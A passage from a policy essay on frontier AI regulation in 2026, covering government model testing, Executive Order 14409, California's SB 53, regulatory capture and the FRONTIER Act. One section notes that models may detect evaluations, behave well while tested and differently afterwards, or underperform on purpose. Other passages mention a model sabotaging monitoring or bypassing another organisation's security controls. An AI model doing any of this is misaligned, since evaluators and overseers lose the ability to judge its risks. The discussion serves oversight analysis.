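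CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a better example of a government learning something a developer had not told it. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whose problems could not have leaked into the training data. GLM-5.2 was similar to an American model released about six months earlier in overall ability, and to one released about four months earlier in cyber ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a previous CAISI test had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

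GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. Z.ai had published no results on the model's cyber ability or safeguards. Findings like CAISI's could directly affect decisions such as government purchases, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

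The strongest of the three interventions, delaying a launch, has the least public evidence to support it. On June 26, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, Reuters reported. Only a small group of vetted partners would get access at first, and OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR's evaluation of the model's ability to act autonomously was inconclusive. The only other independent results, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, indicated that the model had an unusually high level of biological knowledge. Outsiders could not judge from these results whether the delay was justified.

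### Executive Order 14409 and the American AI Security Act

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then:

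1. ask the government whether a model in development counts;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, so 30 days leaves time to follow up a surprising result, but 14 days might not.

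Officials finished the framework by their August deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports, but do not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that only companies that may take part will know the details. According to The Next Web, the framework is unclassified, but the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework leaves out open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a particular model should have been tested or how it performed.

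The framework also does little about foreign models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. CAISI can test these models only once they are public, and its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release.

American developers have some reason to volunteer for testing. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that a company that declines could face criticism if its model later proves harmful to national security. But in *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), issued the same day as the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth".

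On September 18, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This covers more dangers than the order's benchmarking process, which concerns only cyber ability. As with audits, the duty would become a binding limit if a developer had to wait for a favourable result before release.

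### What a clean result is worth

The more dangerous models a test misses, the less a clean result should reassure officials. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models under this test and under a weaker one that catches only 40% of dangerous models.

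| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 70 | 40 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 60 |
| Safe models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a fail | 61% | 47% |

With the better test, 885 models pass, and 30 of them (3.4%) are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous by about two thirds from the original 10%. With the weaker test, a pass lowers it by only about a third.

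A fail matters much more to the government's decision than a pass. In the worked example on learning first, binding limits were the best choice when the probability of danger was above 17%, and waiting was best when it was below 0.7%. If the same cut-offs applied to a single model, a fail on either test would justify binding limits. After a pass on either, light measures would still be the best choice. A pass would lower the probability to 0.7% only if the test caught about 94% of dangerous models.

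A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If it also caught 70% of the dangerous models that passed the first test, the risk after two passes would fall to 1.1%. If it missed the same models, the risk would stay at 3.4%. Governments therefore have good reason to want several evaluators with different methods, even if one is clearly the best.

Tests can be inconclusive, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 was. A law that required testing would have to settle whether a developer could release a model after an inconclusive result.

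### Why tests miss dangerous models

One cause is weak elicitation, where evaluators fail to bring out everything a model can do. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The AI Security Institute capped each attempt on its cyber ranges at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Mythos Preview was still improving near the cap, and the institute expects it would have done better with more tokens. An attacker who can use more tokens might therefore succeed where the evaluators failed.

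A larger budget does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested, as models increasingly do. Such a model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, or score below its ability on a test of skill. Evaluators might then catch most models that are dangerous because they are good at hacking, but far fewer of those that are dangerous because they deceive people.

Test conditions also differ from real use, so a model can look more or less dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. The OECD post, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, attributes the gap between test results and real-world performance to inflated scores and unrealistic test environments. The post, which gives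 its authors' views and not the OECD's official position, recommends testing throughout a system's life and training qualified examiners.

Models also change after they are tested, so results can quickly go out of date. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). About a month earlier, Mythos Preview had failed to finish Cooling Tower.

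### When a pass looks like approval

Supporters of early measures argue that a government should be able to test models whatever it expects from AI. The cases above largely support this. If progress is slow, officials can check exaggerated claims such as Z.ai's and avoid restricting models that don't need it. If progress is fast, they can detect it through repeated testing. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. The institute could see this acceleration because it had been tracking cyber capabilities since 2023.

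The main danger is that people treat a pass as official approval. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory approval, yet Cyber Security News (2026) described the review of GPT-5.6 as a "government-managed approval process". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

This misreading could do more harm than not testing at all. Suppose that, of the 1,000 models in the example, the 100 dangerous ones would each cause a disaster without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent three quarters of the disasters. With safeguards and no testing, 25 disasters would happen. Suppose instead that the government runs the better test and blocks every model that fails, but developers drop the safeguards on every model that passes. The 30 dangerous models that pass would cause 30 disasters. If developers kept the safeguards, those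 models would cause seven or eight.

Testing is therefore useful if people don't treat a pass as a reason to remove other protections. Secrecy makes that mistake more likely, because people who learn only that the government reviewed a model before release may assume that officials found it safe. Officials have some reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train models on them. But officials could still publish which version they tested, which dangers they tested for, how much computation they used, and what they were unable to establish. The AI Security Institute published most of this for Mythos Preview.

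## Whether early light rules protect the largest developers

Some large AI companies have supported rules that apply to them, and critics suspect that such rules shield those companies from competitors. This effect, called entrenchment, occurs when a rule leaves large developers with more of the market than they would have had without it. Showing that a rule costs small companies money is not enough to establish entrenchment. Showing that a few companies dominate AI is not enough either, because the cost of training a frontier model keeps most competitors out with or without a reporting law.

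A rule could entrench large developers in four ways:

- Compliance has fixed costs, such as legal advice and written reports, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.
- Established companies can spare staff to write technical standards, and may write them to suit their own products.
- A law modelled on current practice asks little of companies that already follow it and more of newcomers.
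- Officials who lack expertise depend on the largest developers to explain the technology, and may come to see it as those developers do.

### The economic theory

The best-known version of the argument is in George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which held that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later called this an overclaim. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version that the economist Sam Peltzman defends, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Established drug companies, for example, can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works more easily than small innovators can. The costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. On this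 view, a well-meant AI law could entrench large developers even if none of them lobbied for it.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a company might want a rule that raises its own costs. Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a product standard adds $3 a unit to small firms' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. If the price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra $1 on each unit it still sells.

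In this model the price rises because each extra unit costs the small firms more to produce. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. Most of the cost of a reporting duty, however, is fixed, so a developer pays about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A fixed cost helps the dominant firm only if it drives rivals out or deters new ones. The main question for a reporting law is therefore whether compliance costs enough to deter a company from entering the market.

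In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to AI rules on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They warn that even disclosure may favour companies with more resources. Their evidence includes the finding that large US federal agencies found it easier than small ones to follow an order to list their uses of AI. The warning carries some weight because Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the article, later helped write the California report that recommended more disclosure.

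### A $2 million cost at three sizes of company

Suppose that complying with a transparency law costs every developer $2 million a year. The table shows how large a burden this would be for three companies, and what California's SB 53 would require of each if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
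| $10 million | 20% | Basic model reports and incident reports |
| $500 million | 0.4% | The same, with full duties just above this revenue |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | Full duties |

Without a revenue threshold, the burden on the smallest company would be 5,000 times the burden on the largest. SB 53's revenue threshold removes most of this difference. The smallest company would have to publish only basic facts about its model, which it would probably tell customers anyway. If full compliance costs $2 million, no company subject to the full duties would pay more than 0.4% of its revenue. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company could not avoid the full duties by developing its models in a small subsidiary.

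Comparing the burden with revenue also exaggerates it for a well-funded start-up. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would need investors to pay for that, and even the full $2 million would add less than 1.5% to that cost.

Exempting small companies from rules means the government learns less about them. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected that the compute threshold in the US Commerce Department's reporting proposal could also miss strong models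 and burden open-source projects.

Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because one company may train a model and hundreds of others may modify it. A start-up that spent 10^23 operations adapting a model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 would apparently not count as a frontier developer under SB 53. Although the bill counts computation from fine-tuning, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

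SB 53 would cover the original developer, but with only the lighter duties if it earned little from a model it gave away. The developer would have to report critical incidents it discovered, though it could not see what people did with downloaded copies. For open-weight developers, the law is therefore more likely to produce too little information than to drive them out. A compulsory audit for every release would threaten them more, since a free model may bring in no revenue to pay the auditor.

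### Estimates of the cost

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its proposed rule. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each. If the rule had covered only five companies, as Winter and Bullock thought, each would have spent 1,000 hours. That would cost about $100,000 at $100.61 an hour, a rate that California's economists used for lawyers.

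Three business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the department that its estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. A cost of $815,500 is 0.16% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 8% for one with $10 million. The $2 million in the table is more than twice that cost.

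Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These figures are weak evidence because Rinehart did not check them against any company's records. He has better evidence for his general distrust of official estimates. In 2018 a government audit office found that one agency had underestimated the burden of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated by more than 12 million hours.

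A rule's total cost depends more on how many companies it covers than on how much each one pays. California's economists expected a new risk assessment under the state's privacy law to take each business 120 hours, or $6,768, in its first year. The rule could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, which would bring the total to $354 million. The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have cost 15 companies $815,500 each per year, or about $12 million in total. Evidence that broad privacy or discrimination rules burden small businesses is therefore of little use in judging a law that covers a handful of developers.

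### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Economists have measured how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition. The law took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies collect, share and use personal data.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside vendors that websites use to show advertisements, measure traffic or host videos. During 2018, they repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

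| Measure | One week after the GDPR | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Three quarters of the initial fall in vendor use came within two days of the GDPR's deadline, so the law very probably caused it. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, and services owned by Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. The later recovery is harder to interpret because the industry was already growing and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group. Regulators did not fine anyone in the industry until the end of 2020, so websites may also have returned to their old vendors once they saw no enforcement.

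Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Both results could have occurred even if large vendors did not have lower compliance costs. A website that shares data with a careless vendor takes on some legal risk, so it has a reason to choose a well-known vendor. The same could happen in AI if the law made a hospital legally responsible for its AI developer's failures. SB 53 places its duties on developers and not on their customers, so it gives a hospital little reason to change supplier.

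*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects, based on 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. In the paper's model, little-used apps would go first because developers keep an existing app only if its remaining revenue exceeds the cost of making it comply.

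New apps are different because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If AI is similar, a rule that deterred many start-ups with poor prospects would also deter a few that would have become serious competitors. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

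Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Janßen and colleagues had overlooked Google's first large purge of outdated apps, which happened at about the same time as the GDPR's introduction. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, where developers faced the same law, had no comparable drop. This is a serious objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps.

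It does not account for the survey results in the same study. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect. The survey is fairly good evidence that compliance costs drove some small products off the market, though far fewer than the headline figure suggests.

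The GDPR is only loosely comparable to frontier AI reporting rules. It applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, including one-person app businesses, while the full duties in SB 53 begin at $500 million in revenue. The GDPR also restricts an activity that many companies earn money from, whereas SB 53 does not limit what a developer may sell. In one survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so a small company could be fined more than its annual revenue. The GDPR studies are a better guide to what would happen if a legislature extended costly duties to every company that builds or uses AI.

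### Standards, current practice and expertise

A revenue threshold addresses fixed costs but not the other three mechanisms. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how a company can shape a standard. Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which sold such tools, released software for auditing them and then lobbied for the law, which made bias audits compulsory. Its consultants helped recruit seven co-sponsors for the bill. Pymetrics may have sincerely wanted fairer hiring, but it also had a head start on the audits its competitors would have to pass.

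SB 53 leaves some room for this kind of influence. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The companies with the most safety staff will probably have the most influence over that consensus. They could not use it to exclude anyone directly, because SB 53 does not make release depend on meeting a standard.

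Established developers also had less to change when SB 53 took effect. A company can put the required facts in a model card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model, and the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks. A newcomer has no such documents to start from, but it can copy the structure of its competitors' frameworks for little money. Rules based on current practice are more likely to entrench large developers when the practice, such as running a large security team, is expensive to copy.

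Dependence on developers' expertise is a problem even without new rules. Guha and colleagues cite a US Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI that listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time staff. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, warns that such gaps could make regulation counterproductive. Some early measures, such as hiring experts and testing models, reduce this dependence and so make entrenchment less likely. The voluntary federal testing framework may have the opposite effect. Only companies that might take part know its details, so a new competitor cannot easily prepare for it.

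### Who lobbied, and why it proves little

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for licences for powerful models, and Altman also asked Congress to require independent audits. Large companies and their trade associations have since taken different positions on lighter rules.

| Proposal | In favour | Against, or asking for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting rule, 2024 | No affected company objected to the basic idea, according to Winter and Bullock | OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different details; the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA disputed the cost estimate |
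| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic, with labour, civil society and AI safety groups | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it; the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless amended |

The positions on SB 53 date from September 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The opponents it names in its summary are associations, so the list does not show what small AI developers thought.

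A large developer may support a rule because it wants to burden its competitors, already does what the rule requires, hopes to avoid a stricter law, or believes that the danger is real. Suppose half of all proposed rules would entrench large developers, and these developers back 60% of those rules and 50% of the rest. A large developer's support for a particular rule would then raise the probability that the rule is entrenching from 50% to only about 55%, and its opposition would lower the probability to about 44%.

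The changes to SB 53 after industry opposition suggest that the industry wanted a weaker law more than it wanted to burden small competitors. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared medium-sized companies the full duties. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which made the law cheaper for companies that still had the full duties. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted the law to cover smaller competitors.

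### Which measures carry the risk

Licensing carries the greatest risk of protecting the largest developers. Guha and colleagues call it "particularly susceptible to capture" and expect it to harm competition more than disclosure or registration would. This is partly because a start-up with one model may earn nothing while it waits for approval, whereas a large company can keep selling its other products. Companies also have more to gain from capturing a regulator that can keep competitors off the market.

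Audits carry a moderate risk of protecting the largest developers, depending on who pays. If every developer had to buy a $2 million audit, the smallest company in the earlier example would again lose 20% of its revenue. Guha and colleagues suggest pooled payment as a way to keep auditors independent. A pool could also spread the cost fairly. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would be $1,000 for a company with $10 million in revenue and $5 million for one with $50 billion.

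Private standards are most dangerous when a company must meet them to sell a model or to be protected from lawsuits. A government could reduce the risk by having a public body approve the standards, publishing them for free, and giving small developers a vote on them.

Transparency rules are unlikely to entrench the largest developers if they apply only to large companies, but publishing some information could weaken competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which mandatory disclosure of petrol prices helped sellers coordinate. AI developers could likewise use published training plans to see when a rival was about to release a stronger model, and slow down or speed up accordingly. The Commerce Department proposed asking for plans six months ahead. Governments that want such information should collect it confidentially.

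Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a registry with a few basic fields hardly favour large developers. Most of the cost of incident reporting arises only when something goes wrong. Guha and colleagues recommend it partly because a government needs little technical capacity to run it. SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funds it. The cluster could help researchers study AI safety without asking a large developer for computing time, though it would not let a university match a $500 million training run.

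## Whether transparency rules lead to binding limits or replace them

A company can comply fully with a transparency law and still release a dangerous model. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but sets no minimum level of safety. Some supporters of binding limits therefore fear that transparency rules will replace those limits. Once companies are filing documents, legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with AI and move on. If somebody later proposes licensing, opponents can ask for more time to see how the existing law works. Legislators who meant only to postpone the stricter rule may then never pass it, because they set no date for doing so.

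Supporters of light rules expect them to lead to stricter ones. They argue that officials who read companies' reports learn what a stricter rule should cover, and that auditors, evaluators and watchdogs become a constituency for further regulation.

Both effects could occur at once, and their size depends on how likely the stricter rule already was. If a licensing law had a 5% chance of passing, a transparency law could lower that chance by at most five percentage points but raise it by much more. Substitution is therefore a bigger worry when a strict law is close to passing.

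### Experiments on public support

The most direct evidence of substitution comes from climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers asked people to decide, as if they were policymakers, about two policies. One was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a "nudge", a mild policy that changes people's default choice without forbidding anything, which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

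None of the experiments required participants to give up the tax to get the nudge. In the earlier ones, some participants could choose only between the tax and nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, the researchers varied which policy participants considered first.

| Participants and conditions | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
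|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| Second group, costs of the tax played down | 72% | 63% |
| Second group, costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Third group, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Third group, nudge about pensions instead of energy | 44% | 44% |
| Fourth group, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| Final group, order varied | 70% | 60% |

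Chance could explain the gaps in the second group and the final group, but support fell in all seven comparisons involving the energy nudge. The pension result suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The graduates' answers matter most for legislation because 54% of them had held jobs that influenced public policy.

In the worked example on learning first, a disclosure law that doubled the number of dangers a government discovered was worth having if the government acted on at least 54% of them. In the first experiment, support for the tax with the nudge was 78% of its level without it. In the worst case it was 58%. If the chance of legislation fell in the same proportion, the disclosure law would still be worthwhile, but only barely in the worst case. If the law raised discoveries by only half, the government would have to act on about 71% of them, and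 two of the seven comparisons would fall below that level.

However, legislation isn't really proportional to public support. A fall from 70% to 55% leaves a majority in favour of the tax, but a fall from 61% to 43% removes it. The choices were also hypothetical, and a household energy plan is very different from a law on frontier models.

Voluntary action by companies can have a similar effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned that companies had joined a voluntary environmental programme. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version of the paper (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reported the effect only when nearly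 all companies joined.

Frontier AI comes close to meeting that condition, because the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. The finding also makes the choice harder for opponents of weak laws, because if a legislature rejects a transparency law, companies' voluntary frameworks remain and may reduce support for regulation on their own. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) describes a similar trade-off in a theoretical model, where self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

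### How climate policy grew stricter

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw et al., 2018) argues that a government can choose early policies that remove obstacles to later ones, and illustrates this with Germany and California. Solar subsidies, for example, create companies that want more climate policy and make panels cheaper, so a later carbon price is less of a burden.

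Climate policy starts with few organised supporters and threatens powerful industries. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) therefore recommends that the first measures build new interest groups and win over existing ones. On this view, an early policy that cuts emissions only slightly may be worthwhile because it creates allies.

Germany and California are leaders in climate policy, so they cannot show how often a sequence stalls. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This is evidence that weak climate policies do not generally prevent stronger ones. It is weaker evidence that weak policies cause stronger ones, because a country whose voters grew steadily more worried would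 also adopt mild policies first and strict ones later.

A transparency law creates fewer allies for stricter regulation than a solar subsidy does. SB 53 gives work to some compliance staff and state officials, but most of them have no financial reason to want licensing. Illinois's audit requirement will create more allies, because firms will earn money from checking AI developers. Those firms may then lobby for audits in other states, which would help bring about stricter rules but might also produce audits designed to suit the auditors.

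### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Some accounts of the fight over SB 1047 describe it as a case of substitution, in which a weak bill replaced a strong one. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that supply computing power. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of its most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

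The order of events suggests that transparency rules did not replace binding limits. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024, a year before he signed the lighter SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have caused the veto. Legislators also dropped audits from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before either became law. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law. The strict versions probably failed because they lacked support, although the prospect of a milder law may have made them easier to abandon.

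SB 53 also changed what at least one company asked for. OpenAI had opposed the law, but on August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

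That definition would cover the July incident but not, for example, a model sabotaging its developer's own monitoring or a spy stealing the developer's own weights. OpenAI asked for a broader duty than the one it had opposed, but a company can also use such a request to define the amendment before legislators write a stricter one.

The request came ten days before August 31, after which California's legislature generally cannot pass bills in an even-numbered year. Newsom was still seeking recommendations on wider incident reporting in September, which suggests the gap in the law remained. An amendment that went further than OpenAI's proposal would be good evidence that a light law can grow stricter, but one that adopted only OpenAI's definition would be much less clear evidence.

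### The FRONTIER Act

The clearest attempt to turn the state laws into something stricter is the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill developed out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026).

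Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how the July version builds on SB 53's frameworks and incident reports.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety framework | The law lists topics and the company decides the rest | A federal official sets minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audits for large developers; continuing assessment for the largest |
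| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable if someone is hurt | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Power to restrict a model | None | Temporary federal orders when catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". These developers are companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The organisation would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

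This is a real standard, unlike anything in SB 53, but it could permit very dangerous models. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $1 trillion and had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost $50 trillion. The expected loss would be $500 billion, less than the benefits, so the model would pass. Legislators who wanted a firmer limit could cap the probability of catastrophe regardless of the benefits.

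Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the official in charge must review the requirements for frameworks every year and can tighten them. The same official must review the coverage thresholds every two years but can only raise them, which is the wrong direction for supporters of stricter rules. The compute threshold starts at 10^26 operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. As training becomes more efficient, the requirements could grow stricter while applying to fewer important models.

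Two LessWrong posts identify other weaknesses. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July bill left out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, even though it lets members of the public report incidents. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the draft had authorised $100 million a year and special hiring powers for CAISI, whereas the bill gives its duties to a new office and barely specifies how that office would work. An office without money or experts would learn little from the reports it received, which undermines the main argument for starting with light rules.

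The bill would also displace the state laws it borrows from, so a federal transparency law could replace stricter state rules even if it did not weaken support for stricter federal ones.

Congress has moved more slowly than the sponsors hoped. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary on November 19 of an updated version that adds corrective orders, with the full text still to come. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

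### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators have discussed a more direct limit. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

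Blocking a release prevents harm if officials recognise the danger beforehand. A duty of care lets a court judge whether a developer took enough precautions, usually after something has gone wrong, so like other liability rules it is weak against disasters too large for a developer to pay for.

The negotiators are Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By September 14 they had published no text and had not agreed how much power the government should have. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. This draft is weaker evidence than the FRONTIER Act of a turn towards binding limits, because its terms were reported by unnamed people close to the talks and could easily change.

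### Light laws or the summer's incidents

By the autumn of 2026, members of both parties were proposing rules much stricter than SB 53. The timing of these proposals helps distinguish between their possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | A Senate proposal includes a duty of care for AI developers |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
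| By June 2026 | Illinois legislators approve yearly outside audits |
| Early June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act includes independent verification |
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| July 23, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
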